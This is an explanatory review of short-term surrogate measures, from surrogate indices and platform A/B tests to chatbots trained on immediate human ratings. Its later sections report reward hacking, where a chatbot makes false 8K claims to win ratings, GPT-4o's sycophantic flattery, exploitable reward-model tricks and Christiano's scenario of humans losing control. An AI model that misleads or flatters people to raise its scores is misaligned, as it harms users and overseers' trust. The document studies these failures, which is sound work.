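| Surrogacy | Among people with the same *S* and *X*, treated and untreated people do equally well in the long run (the Prentice criterion) | The treatment has an effect that the short-term outcomes miss, or something unmeasured affects both *S* and *Y* |
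| Comparability | People with the same *S* and *X* have the same long-term outcomes in both datasets | The relationship differs between places, periods or kinds of treatment |

A/B tests usually satisfy the first assumption by design. Surrogacy is much harder to defend. For example, smaller classes might raise children's later earnings by improving their social skills, without raising their test scores. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026) gives the example of a job training programme in which unmeasured ability or motivation affects both whether people find work quickly and how much they earn years later. Comparability gets less attention, and Athey and colleagues say researchers rarely even state it.

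Measuring more short-term outcomes can improve these predictions. Athey and colleagues imagine a company that uses clicks on an advertisement to predict purchases. Its past advertisements were informative, so people who clicked were often interested in the product. If the company tests a clickbait advertisement, clicks will rise but purchases may not. Predicting purchases from both clicks and time spent on the seller's website would be less misleading, because people who clicked out of curiosity will probably leave quickly.

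Researchers can't use the two datasets to check whether the three assumptions hold, because no one in them has both a known treatment and a known long-term outcome. To test the method, they need an experiment that has already run for years.

### A test with nine years of data

Athey and colleagues used data from GAIN, a programme that helped welfare recipients in California find work. In Riverside, researchers randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group in the late 1980s, then followed both groups for 36 quarters, or nine years. Over that period, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2.

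Athey and colleagues then set the long-term results aside and tried to predict them. They built an index from data on 13,725 people at three other Californian sites, using employment, earnings and welfare receipt in the early quarters to predict average employment over nine years. They also calculated a naive estimate by assuming that the average effect so far would continue.

| Quarters of data used | Naive estimate (percentage points) | Surrogate index (percentage points) |
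|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 8.7 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 11.0 | 4.7 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

The programme had a large early effect that later faded, so the naive estimate at six quarters was nearly twice the true figure. The index came close because it weights early employment by how strongly it was linked to nine-year employment at the other sites. On this evidence, a government could have had a good estimate after 18 months.

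But Athey and colleagues could tell that six quarters were enough only because they had the nine-year results. A researcher who stopped after one or two quarters would have greatly underestimated the programme's effect. They therefore propose a public library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies. This resembles the trial-level evidence required in medicine, and it has the same limitation when applied to a new kind of programme.

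The index also gave a good estimate even though one of its assumptions was false. People in Riverside had nine-year employment about 1.1 percentage points lower than similar people at the other sites who had the same results over the first six quarters. That gap is too large to plausibly be due to chance, so the comparability assumption failed. The failure may have caused little error because a gap that affects treated and untreated people equally disappears when researchers subtract one group's average from the other's.

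If researchers drop either the comparability or the surrogacy assumption, they cannot tell from the short-term data whether the programme helped. If they drop comparability and allow any logically possible relationship, the true effect could lie anywhere from −7.6 to +19.4 percentage points. If they drop surrogacy instead, the range is −18.6 to +12.4.

### Two weeks against two months at Netflix

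Netflix has published the largest check of this kind on a platform. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) examined 200 tests of Netflix's personalisation algorithms, with 1,098 treatment groups. It used the first 14 days of a measure to predict that measure's daily average over 63 days, then compared the prediction with the actual average.

The two methods reached the same statistical conclusion (a significant gain, a significant loss or neither) about 95% of the time. But about 79% of the 63-day results were not statistically significant, so an analyst who ignored the data and always answered "no clear effect" would have been right 79% of the time.

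Of the changes that the index would have led Netflix to launch, 79% had a significant benefit over 63 days. The index identified 65% of all the changes that had a significant benefit, and it never recommended a change that turned out to be significantly harmful.

Zhang and colleagues argue that missing a third of the good changes is acceptable because shorter tests let Netflix run more of them. To find as many improvements as before, Netflix would need about 1 / 0.65 = 1.54 times as many experiments, and with two-week tests it could run up to four times as many. The argument assumes that extra tests cost little and that the benefits of separate changes add up. It is much stronger for a website than for medicine, where patients may have no alternative to a drug that a trial wrongly rejects.

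However, the "long term" here is only nine weeks. The outcome also includes the first 14 days, so the index already included data from more than a fifth of the period it was predicting. Effects on how often people return can take longer than nine weeks to develop. Experts who contributed to the report by Sigerson and colleagues said that on social media, a change to the ranking of posts may take about a month to reach half of its eventual effect on daily users. If the effect grows at a steadily slowing rate, with half of the remainder appearing each month, a two-week test would show about 28% of the full effect and a 63-day test about 77%.

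*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) also had encouraging results over a longer horizon, using an index to predict revenue from customers over 18 months. With more than a month of data, the index's estimates of the treatment effect were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue. Targeting customers by their raw revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably improve on the company's existing practice. Sigerson and colleagues caution that the comparison between targeting on the index and targeting on the true outcome had little statistical power.

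### When the short-term result points the wrong way

For their August 2026 report, Sigerson and colleagues drew on a one-day workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most participants thought that effects rarely change direction between the short and the long run. Researchers at Microsoft, for instance, had looked for an experiment with a significant effect in one direction early on and a significant effect in the other direction later, and found none.

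The experts said reversals are more common in three areas. The first is any change to the quality or relevance of what users see. The second is aggressive monetisation in games, which raises revenue until players leave. The third is pricing, especially where some customers book further ahead than others, because a short test may capture an unrepresentative sample of bookings.

In the clearest case involving quality, Facebook removed some of the quality filters from the feeds of a randomly chosen group of users, in what it called a "minimal integrity holdout". The most important of these were the filters against clickbait and pages built mainly to show advertisements. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that after one month, these users were more active on most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after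 two years they were less active than other users. The one-month figures come from an internal Facebook document and the two-year result from a 2023 book by Horwitz.

In an experiment on Bing, its search engine, Microsoft deliberately made the search results less relevant. Users worked harder at refining their queries to complete the same task, but they gradually lost confidence and came back less often. A company that judged the change by the number of queries might have thought it was a success.

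Short tests can also lead a company to abandon a change that would have served its own goals. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style, and after three weeks people were watching 0.5% less. By three months, they were watching more than the comparison group. When Facebook began sending only the most relevant notifications, time spent on the platform fell at first but was higher than in the comparison group a year later.

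It is hard to know how unusual these cases are. The experts suspected that published work exaggerates how common reversals are, because reversals make interesting stories, but they agreed that systematic public evidence is scarce. Companies usually stop a test early if its result looks very good or very bad, and reserve long tests for their most important changes. The impression that reversals are rare therefore comes partly from experiments that ended before a reversal could appear. Many of the experts work for the platforms and have seen unpublished results that outsiders can't check.

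### The Pandora advertising experiment

Even if the direction of an effect stays the same, its size can change enough to affect a decision. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by the internet radio service Pandora on how listeners respond to advertising. The experiment covered almost 35 million listeners and ran for 21 months, from June 2014 to April 2016. Pandora assigned listeners to nine levels of advertising, and those at the highest level heard 84% more advertisements per hour than those at the lowest.

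By the final month, each extra advertisement per hour had reduced listening time by about 2.1%. The effect was roughly three times as large as a one-month experiment would have found, and it levelled off only after 12 to 15 months. Goli and colleagues suggest that listeners need time to notice a change in advertising and that their habits shift slowly. Most of the decline came from people who listened on fewer days or stopped using Pandora altogether, and only about 18% came from shorter listening on the days they used it.

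A company deciding how many advertisements to play has to weigh the revenue against the listeners it will lose. A one-month test would have shown Pandora that advertising drives listeners away, but would have captured only about a third of the loss.

*Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* describes a second Pandora experiment, with more than seven million users over 18 months. As in the first, the effect on listening took more than a year to stabilise, but the effect on paid subscriptions settled in less than six months. How long a test needs to run therefore depends on the outcome being measured as well as the product.

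### Hidden differences between users

Goli and colleagues also asked what Pandora would have concluded without an experiment. Advertisers wanted some audiences more than others, so the number of advertisements a person heard depended partly on their age and city. An analyst could compare people who heard more advertisements with people who heard fewer, but city dwellers, for example, might hear more advertisements and also listen less for unrelated reasons.

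The researchers tried several standard methods of adjusting for such differences, using 21 months of data on millions of people, and the results were often biased. The observational estimates exaggerated how much advertising reduces listening. They also suggested that more advertising would lower the number of paid subscriptions, whereas the experiment showed that it raised them.

Similar hidden differences can distort the predictions of a surrogate index, although this wasn't a test of one. Building an index starts with learning from historical data how short-term behaviour relates to long-term outcomes. People with a lot of free time use a platform heavily this week and will probably use it heavily next year. Suppose each extra hour of use this week goes with ten extra hours over the following year but causes only four of them. A new feature that adds half an hour this week would then add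 two hours over the year, but the index would predict five.

*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) makes the same point, and adds that a company could see engagement rise while retention falls, a form of the surrogate paradox. Hung and Chen propose correcting for the hidden factor with measurements related to it, such as test scores from before a training programme and surveys of motivation afterwards. Their estimates were close to the experimental results for Job Corps, a US training programme, in cases where the standard index was biased. The method still assumes that the treatment affects the long-term outcome only through the short-term ones.

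Companies can avoid much of this problem by using past experiments to estimate a trial-level association between short-term and long-term effects, as medical researchers do. The experts preferred this approach where it is possible, but few companies have enough long experiments. As in cancer screening trials, chance can create an association where none exists. When analysts shuffle the treatment labels at random, which removes any real effects, they still find a strong relationship between the short-term and long-term "effects". One remedy is to split each experiment's users into two random halves and compare the short-term effect in one half with the long-term effect in the other.

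In practice, many companies simply take the short-term effect on the measure they care about as a guide to the long-term effect on the same measure. The experts said that more elaborate indices often do no better, and that managers distrust a number when nobody can explain why it moved.

### Metric gaming

A surrogate that worked in past experiments can stop working once people start trying to increase it. One of the experts called this "metric gaming". Suppose a company finds that product changes that increased the number of people active on day 7 also increased the number active on day 60. A team that wants to increase day-7 activity could send everyone a notification every seven days. People would then come back because of the notification, rather than because the product had improved, as in the earlier experiments. Their activity on day 7 would be a much weaker predictor of whether they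 will still be active on day 60.

The measurement is still accurate, but the reason behind it has changed, as when paracetamol lowers a fever. The surrogate index's comparability assumption fails because people with the same short-term results no longer have the same long-term prospects. Athey and colleagues mention "teaching to the test" in schools as a similar problem.

If a company runs thousands of experiments and launches the changes with the best predicted results, it will tend to select changes for which the prediction is too high, even if nobody intends this. Some predictions will be too high by chance, and others because the change raises the short-term number without adding lasting value. Validating the index on a random sample of past changes would not show how much worse it performs on the changes the company selects.

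The experts generally thought that an index works only for the kind of experiment that produced it. For example, an index built from notification tests could be very misleading about changes to how posts are ranked. It can also become outdated as the company's notifications change.

### Why predictions can look too certain

An effect estimated from a surrogate index usually has a much narrower confidence interval than one measured directly on the long-term outcome. People's behaviour over a year varies for many reasons that nobody can predict from their first week, and the index leaves that variation out.

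If the short-term measures explain 20% of the variation in the long-term outcome, the standard deviation of the predictions is only √0.20 ≈ 0.45 times that of the real outcomes. With a very large historical dataset, the standard error of the treatment effect shrinks by the same factor, as if the company had run an experiment five times as large. This gain in precision is real if the assumptions hold, but otherwise the company gets a narrow interval around the wrong number, because the interval accounts only for chance.

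The GAIN results show how misleading a narrow confidence interval can be. With only one quarter of data, the index predicted an effect of 1.1 percentage points with a standard error of 0.3, for a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5 to 1.7. The measured effect was 6.4 percentage points. Employment in one quarter is a weak predictor of employment over the next nine years, so the predictions varied little and the interval was narrow.

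Sigerson and colleagues warn that a precise estimate that later proves wrong can destroy trust in the method. They point out that companies often have too few long experiments to detect when an index is failing. The report concludes that there is no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment.

### Retention is not welfare

GAIN's long-term outcomes were employment and earnings, which matter directly to the people in the programme. Platforms usually try to predict retention (whether people keep using the service) or revenue. These are the company's goals and only proxies for whether the service is good for its users. In medicine, the corresponding outcome would be whether patients keep taking a drug, rather than whether it makes them healthier.

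Retention partly reflects welfare, since the Facebook and Bing experiments suggest that people often abandon a service that wastes their time. But people may also keep using a service out of habit or because their friends use it. Cunningham and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, who wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules, even when they later say they dislike the posts.

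Some platforms ask users whether a particular post was worth their time. Few people answer, so companies train models to predict what everyone else would have said. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that the correlation between its predictions and people's actual answers was typically only about 0.2. Broader measures, such as well-being and satisfaction, are even harder to use because changes to ranking seldom affect them enough for a typical experiment to detect. This could mean that the effects are small, or that the tests are too short and the measures too crude.

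A company can therefore predict its long-term target accurately and still make its users worse off. In the Pandora experiment, extra advertising led more listeners to pay $4.99 a month for the ad-free version. Those subscriptions would raise an index of subscription revenue, even though some of those listeners were paying because Pandora had made the free service worse for them.

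## AI systems trained on immediate human feedback

Online platforms mostly use quick measurements to choose between product versions their staff have already designed. Developers who train a chatbot on human ratings go further by using a quick measurement to shape its behaviour. Repeated training can turn a small difference between what people rate highly and what helps them into a large one.

### Christiano's argument

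Paul Christiano, who had helped develop RLHF, argued in a widely discussed blog post, *What failure looks like* (2019), that machine learning would make this a general problem.

His argument starts from trial and error, which works well for any goal that people can measure over a short time. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that win votes. Trial and error doesn't work for helping Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice, because the consequences may take years to appear and people may never agree on how to measure them. For that, the campaigner has to understand why a piece of advice would be good for Bob.

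It is easier to raise people's reported satisfaction with life than to help them live well, and easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime. Institutions already tend to favour the goals that are easier to measure. Christiano expects machine learning to increase this imbalance because it can search through a vast number of strategies, but only if there is a way to score them.

Delay also limits how often a developer can learn from a model's mistakes. Twenty rounds of feedback, each on the newest version of the model, take 20 days if people can rate the replies within a day, but ten years if the developer has to wait six months to see whether the advice in them helped.

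Christiano then described a "slow-rolling catastrophe" that might follow once such systems run much of society. Companies would raise profits by manipulating customers, and police forces would reduce complaints by hiding their failures. People would correct these problems for a while by choosing better proxies. Eventually the system would become too complicated for them to understand, and they would have to automate the corrections, using some other easily measured goal.

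This forecast starts from the claim that machine learning helps most with goals people can measure quickly, but it is far more speculative than that claim. Only the narrower claim matters for chatbots trained on ratings.

### Objections and replies

Critics point out that institutions have long faced pressure to chase short-term numbers and have mostly resisted it. The largest technology companies have enough cash to ignore such numbers. Governments heavily regulate industries that could do serious harm, and politicians often neglect even simple targets such as economic growth. A company that chases short-term retention may also lose customers later, as Microsoft's experiment with worse search results suggests.

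Christiano replied that his argument doesn't require competition to become fiercer. Organisations pursue a mixture of goals, and if machine learning makes the measurable ones easier to achieve, organisations that concentrate on those will succeed more often and gain control of more resources. He also noted that long-run profit and survival are easy to measure. A company can therefore learn to look years ahead without serving its customers any better. Pandora, for example, received money from listeners who paid to escape its advertisements.

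Another blog post, *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, questions why machine learning should differ from earlier technology. Its main example is George Dantzig, who in the late 1940s invented an efficient method for solving a large class of optimisation problems. When he used it to plan his own diet, the computed diet included 500 gallons of vinegar. After he removed vinegar from the options, it included 200 bouillon cubes a day. He gave up and ate a sensible diet. On this view, people try a new tool on everything, notice where it gives bad answers, and stop using it there.

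But Dantzig could see that the recommendation was absurd before he ate anything. Defenders of Christiano's argument reply that modern systems make subtler mistakes and often act without a person checking each step. A further problem with training on ratings is that the rater has to notice a bad answer, while the answer itself influences what the rater believes.

Another question in the same critique is why we should single out measurability when machine learning has other weaknesses, such as needing large amounts of data and being poor at working out causes. One reply is that researchers will probably overcome the other weaknesses as models improve, and the measurability problem is the most likely to remain. That seems plausible, since a more capable model trained on the wrong score may get better at raising that score.

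The most important disagreement for training is about how models generalise. A developer might train a model only on tasks with quick feedback and rely on it to apply the same good sense to slower ones, much as people do when they start an unfamiliar job with only vague instructions. Christiano accepts that models may learn to plan over much longer periods than they saw in training, but he doubts that this will lead them to pursue what people want instead of what people measured. A model that has learned to win approval within a minute might learn to plan for approval over a year. He considers this an open empirical question.

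In the discussion below the post, the researcher Carl Shulman doubted that a half-controlled world would last. He argued that if people had fairly trustworthy AI, they would use it to build better systems and undo the damage. If they had lost the ability to do that, they would soon lose control altogether. Christiano agreed that the intermediate period might be brief, and said he expected people to solve the problem well enough to avoid a catastrophe.

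### An experiment with hindsight

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a small version of the problem in *RLHS* by comparing chatbots trained on ratings given right after a conversation with chatbots trained on ratings given once the consequences were known.

Their main task was advising shoppers. Each shopper has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and can buy one of three products or none. The chatbot has a table of each product's features and price. The shopper can't see the table and has to ask.

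The researchers defined the true utility of each choice so they could compare ratings with real benefit. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that doesn't meet the requirement scores −1. Buying one that meets it scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so a shopper who pays $500 when the cheapest suitable product is $400 scores 0.8.

A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, provided the training ratings instead of people. It played the shopper, decided what to buy, and then chose between two conversations based on which it preferred. It made this choice immediately after the purchase decision for one version of the chatbot, but for the other it first received a simulated consequence, such as whether the television it had bought had 8K resolution. The researchers collected 10,000 comparisons for each task and used them to train two small models, Llama-2-7B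 and Llama-3-8B.

With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily during training while true utility fell below zero, an example of overoptimisation. With hindsight ratings, satisfaction and utility rose together. In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of the three televisions had 8K resolution, while the one trained on hindsight ratings correctly stated that none did. Satisfaction and utility diverged in the same way when chatbots were trained to recommend restaurants and online courses.

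They then tried two of the shopping chatbots on 200 people recruited online, 100 for each chatbot. Each participant worked through one of ten scenarios, asking about the required feature or the price and reading replies the chatbot had generated in advance. After deciding what to do, participants rated the service from 1 to 5. Those who had bought something then found out whether it met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and the buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

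| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference from about −0.2 to +0.3 points. The second ratings differed by about 1.1 points, with an interval from 0.7 to 1.4. These intervals are somewhat too narrow because they treat the participants as independent, when everyone in the same scenario with the same chatbot read the same prepared answers. The results therefore depend on the ten scenarios as well as the 200 people. However, Liang and colleagues report that the hindsight model did consistently better across the scenarios, so one unusual scenario probably doesn't explain the result.

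In medical terms, the training method is the treatment, the immediate rating is the surrogate, and true utility is the clinical endpoint. The rating fails Prentice's definition of a surrogate because the treatment had a large effect on the endpoint and no detectable effect on the surrogate. A company that compared these two chatbots in an A/B test of immediate satisfaction would have detected no difference between them.

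The training method also seems to have affected how informative the ratings were. Among people who used the hindsight model, those who gave higher immediate ratings tended to have made better choices, while the other model's ratings had no significant correlation with the quality of people's choices. A group of 100 people is too small to rule out a weak correlation, but the result fits the idea that training on a rating can make it less informative, as with the platforms' metric gaming.

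### How the chatbot influences the rater's forecast

A shopper who rates a chatbot's advice before seeing how the purchase turns out has to predict the result, mostly from information the chatbot has just supplied. The chatbot can therefore get a higher rating either by helping the shopper choose well or by making the shopper too optimistic.

Liang and colleagues express the difference with two averages. In simplified form, let *s* be the facts, such as which televisions have 8K resolution, and let *z* be the shopper's state of mind after the conversation. *U*(*s*, *z*) is how well things turn out for the shopper given *s* and *z*.

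value before the outcome = average of *U*(*s*, *z*), with *s* drawn from the shopper's beliefs

value after the outcome = average of *U*(*s*, *z*), with *s* drawn from a separate model of the world

The shopper's state of mind affects both values because it determines what the shopper buys. In the first line, it also determines the beliefs used to judge the purchase, which the chatbot can change. The second line instead uses facts from a source that the conversation can't influence.

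Suppose again that none of the televisions has 8K resolution. If the chatbot admits this, the shopper buys nothing and scores 0. If it claims that the cheapest one has 8K, the shopper may be 90% sure the claim is true and buy it. The shopper then expects a score of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, but the real score is −1. A rater who judges the conversation immediately will prefer the false answer (0.8 against 0), while one who waits for the delivery will prefer the honest answer (0 against −1). Training on the immediate rating therefore rewards the false claim, even if nobody intends to build a dishonest chatbot.

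The researchers argue that the simulated consequences don't have to be accurate for this method to help. If the simulator has no access to the conversation, exaggerating can't change the simulated facts, so the chatbot gains nothing by it. Errors in the simulator can still do harm, though. If cheap televisions never broke in the simulation, training would reward a chatbot for steering shoppers towards them. The simulated outcome is therefore a surrogate too, and somebody has to check it against what really happens.

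### How far the result reaches

The shopping task is unusually simple because each requirement is a single fact, the outcome is known as soon as the product arrives, and the researchers decided in advance how much each outcome is worth. By contrast, someone who asks whether to leave a job or a marriage may never find out whether the advice was right. The participants were also role-playing shoppers with assigned requirements, not spending their own money, and they gave their "later" rating shortly after the first. The experiment shows that a rating can mislead when the rater lacks a crucial fact, but it did not measure anyone's long-term benefit.

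People tested the finished models but did not supply the training ratings, so we can't be sure that human ratings would have produced the same drift. The models were also small by current standards. A more capable model might give better advice, but it might also be better at making a bad choice sound attractive. The researchers expect that longer and more complicated situations will need more elaborate simulations.

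Some evidence suggests that the effects spread beyond the training task. The researchers trained models only on shopping, then gave them standard tests of honesty and related qualities. On questions designed to reveal invented facts, Llama-3-8B scored 0.41 before the extra training, 0.38 after training on immediate ratings and 0.52 after training with hindsight. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, the three scores were 68.5%, 70.0% and 66.7%, where lower is better. The differences in sycophancy are small, so the improvement was clearer for factual accuracy.

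### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's widely used chatbot, ChatGPT, ran on a model called GPT-4o, which the company updated every few months. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how one of these updates went wrong.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. For the April update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. The company notes that this signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer a more agreeable answer. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

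Before its release, the update generally scored well on standard sets of questions, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about the change in tone. However, they hadn't specifically reported sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process didn't test for it. OpenAI released the update on the strength of the scores and A/B results, despite the testers' vague unease.

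The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company knew something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test missed the failure partly because it relied on the same kind of evidence as the new reward signal. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between two replies, and how much people used the model. If users reward flattery, a model trained on their approval will also do well in a test of their approval. Some confirmatory trials of cancer drugs had a similar weakness because they reused the original surrogate.

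The incident is weaker evidence about the cause. OpenAI combined several changes in the update, including new ways of using a person's earlier conversations, and each had looked beneficial when tested separately. It did not publish an experiment that removed only the thumbs data. OpenAI wrote its account within days of the rollback and called its explanation an early assessment. It also gave no estimate of how many people followed bad advice from the new model, or what happened to them.

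Fast feedback also helped end the problem. Usage and user reports from the first two days after the release persuaded OpenAI to act. Flattery is easy to recognise once enough people have seen it. If an update had instead made users slightly more dependent or slightly worse informed over several months, neither the A/B test nor the first weekend of complaints would likely have revealed it.

### A trial of personal advice

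Researchers have to follow people for weeks to find out how a chatbot affects them over that time. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a randomised trial in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, did this with 2,302 people.

Each participant talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Eight of the nine groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships. These groups differed in the model's instructions, such as whether to emphasise safety or concrete action, and in whether the model had access to personal details about the user. The ninth group, a control, discussed hobbies and interests. Participants answered questions about their mood and well-being before and after the conversation, and again two to three weeks later. About 95% completed the final survey.

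At the follow-up, about 75% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the model's advice, compared with 60% of the control group. People followed serious advice almost as readily as trivial advice, with more than 60% reporting that they followed it when the suggested action was rated as having high or very high stakes. These figures are self-reported, and some participants may have wanted to please the researchers.

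The advice had no detectable lasting effect on well-being compared with talking about hobbies. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower on a combined measure of well-being than people who had talked about hobbies (interval −0.15 to −0.03). Two to three weeks later, the difference was −0.02 (interval −0.07 to 0.04). The immediate measurement alone would have made the personal conversations look worse than the chats about hobbies.

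The trial also shows why a control group matters. Among people who had discussed a problem, well-being improved more in those who followed the advice than in those who didn't. Those who followed it also rated it as more helpful, by about one point on a five-point scale. The same differences appeared in the control group, where the advice was about hobbies. People who follow advice may be more motivated or hopeful to begin with, just as the patients who responded to treatment in CAST were healthier. A company that surveyed only the users who had discussed a problem would not have this comparison, and might conclude that its advice worked.

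### No benefit is different from harm

Luettgau and colleagues found no evidence that the conversations left people worse off at the follow-up. Between 6 and 8% of participants in each group developed clearly worse symptoms of depression or anxiety, and the rate was about the same in the control group. The researchers had added a filter that replaced at least one potentially harmful reply for 22 of the 2,302 participants, so the trial can't show how those replies would have affected people.

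The missing benefit is also hard to interpret. The control group also talked to a chatbot that gave them advice, so if any pleasant conversation with a chatbot helps people a little, this comparison would not detect it. A useful suggestion about someone's career might take longer than three weeks to help, or might improve their job without changing their general well-being score. The trial does make it unlikely that one conversation about a problem, compared with one about hobbies, causes a large lasting gain or loss in well-being.

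The earlier study didn't test people in crisis or people who use chatbots for hours every day. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a randomised trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, looked at more sustained use. Its 981 participants used a chatbot for four weeks and exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it, an average of about 11 a day each. The researchers set three types of conversation topic and tracked four outcomes, including loneliness, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

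Dependence is a particularly useful outcome to measure because it may look like success in a company's own figures. But comparisons between heavy and light users are hard to interpret, even within a randomised trial. According to the study, some people turn to chatbots to cope with loneliness, so if heavy users are lonelier, their loneliness could be a cause or an effect of their use.

Neither trial tested a training method. The British researchers varied the topic of the conversation, the model's instructions and its access to personal details, but every participant talked to the same May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is almost a year older than the sycophantic update. If its advice did not improve well-being, the cause might be training on immediate ratings or the limits of any 20-minute conversation.

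In an exploratory analysis, people were more likely to follow advice from conversations in which the model flattered them or sought validation. The researchers found this only after breaking an overall measure of sycophancy, which had shown no clear link, into parts. The result justifies another experiment but is too weak to show that flattery makes people follow advice.

A direct test would randomly assign people to chatbots that differed only in their training, then follow those people for months. The shopping experiment varied the training but followed people only until they learned what they had bought, and the two longer trials followed people for weeks without varying the training.

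### Training for long-term well-being

Some researchers want developers to change the goal of training without waiting for such a test. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) argues that on personal matters, the answer people want to hear is often not the one that serves them best. It proposes that every provider offer at least one widely available, opt-in mode that aims at the user's long-term well-being.

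*Position* cites the British trial as evidence that people take advice from chatbots without becoming better off. It also cites a 2025 study by Cheng and colleagues, which found that models protect users' feelings and go along with questionable assumptions much more often than people do. These findings suggest room for improvement, but they don't show that a model trained for long-term well-being would do better. *Position* argues for such a model but doesn't test one.

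Making the mode optional avoids imposing someone else's idea of a good life on every user, but it would make the results harder to judge. People who choose a mode that challenges them may already be more determined to change, so they might do better whichever mode they used. A provider could instead offer the mode to a random half of its users and compare everyone who received the offer with everyone who did not. That comparison would be fair, though it would understate the benefit to those who accepted.

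Sample size is not the main obstacle. By the formula in the first section, a trial could reliably detect a difference of one-twentieth of a standard deviation in well-being with 2 × 7.84 / 0.05² ≈ 6,300 people in each group. Luettgau and colleagues cite an estimate of 800 million users for GPT-4o at the time of their trial, so a large provider would need only a tiny fraction of its users. It would still have to persuade them to answer surveys for months, and its staff would have to agree on what to ask.

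*Training* a model on such a result is much harder. A trial only has to show whether people did better with one model than with another, but training works best with a score for each reply. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, the average participant exchanged about 300 messages over the four weeks. If someone is less lonely at the end, it is hard to tell which messages helped, or whether the improvement came from a new friend. A developer would probably have to train on a prediction of later well-being made from the conversation, and that prediction would be another surrogate.

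## How far medicine's experience carries over to AI training

A clinical trial uses a surrogate endpoint to test an existing drug, and the result doesn't change the drug. In AI training, the developer uses the score to change the model, so any behavior that raises the score becomes more common, even if it doesn't improve the outcome the score is meant to track.

Optimizing for a proxy is to some extent a problem in medicine too. Drug companies choose which compounds to develop partly by their effect on a marker, and the doctors in the ACCORD trial kept adding drugs to lower blood sugar. But they choose from a limited number of compounds and doses, while training searches a vast range of possible responses.

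The problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, attribute the best-known wording to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Taken literally, this is too broad, because some imperfect proxies remain useful however hard a developer optimises them.

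### Choosing the best of many responses

Suppose a chatbot writes 100 responses to a question and the developer shows the user the one with the highest proxy score. Assume that the proxy and the true benefit are jointly normal across responses, with a correlation of 0.6. If both are measured in standard deviations from their averages, a response with a proxy score of *x* has an expected benefit of 0.6*x*. The highest of 100 normal draws is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen response has an expected benefit of about 0.6 × 2.5 = 1.5.

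A perfect measure would have gained 2.5, so the noise removes 40% of the possible improvement. But it never makes further selection harmful. Choosing from 10,000 responses instead of 100 raises the expected gain from 1.5 to 2.3.

The score does exaggerate the gain. If the proxy equals the true benefit plus independent noise, a correlation of 0.6 means the benefit accounts for 0.6² = 36% of the proxy's variance. On average, 36% of the winning response's lead over an average response is real and the rest is noise. Striking results from a single early drug trial tend to shrink in later trials for the same reason.

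This result depends on the noise being normally distributed. Suppose instead that one response in 1,000 contains a trick, such as a phrase that the reward model badly overrates. A response with the trick scores higher than any ordinary response but is only of average benefit.

| Responses to choose from | Gain with normal noise | Gain if 1 in 1,000 contains the trick |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
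| 100 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| 10,000 | 2.3 | 0.0 |

The trick hardly matters when the developer chooses among a few responses, because it rarely appears. When there are 10,000, the chosen response nearly always contains it, and the developer would do as well by choosing at random.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang study this difference mathematically. They call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation stops helping and strong when it does harm. If the errors are normally distributed, the correlation between the proxy and the goal among the top scorers shrinks towards zero, but extremely slowly. If the errors follow a power law, under which extreme values are far more common, that correlation can become negative. For power-law errors, they roughly estimate that a proxy with a correlation of 0.9 is safe only for picking about the top half of the options, and that picking the top 1% requires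 a correlation of 0.99995.

The harm can be unlimited if the largest errors occur where the true outcome is worst. Something similar happened in the previous section's shopping experiment, where a false claim about a television raised the rating because it misled the shopper.

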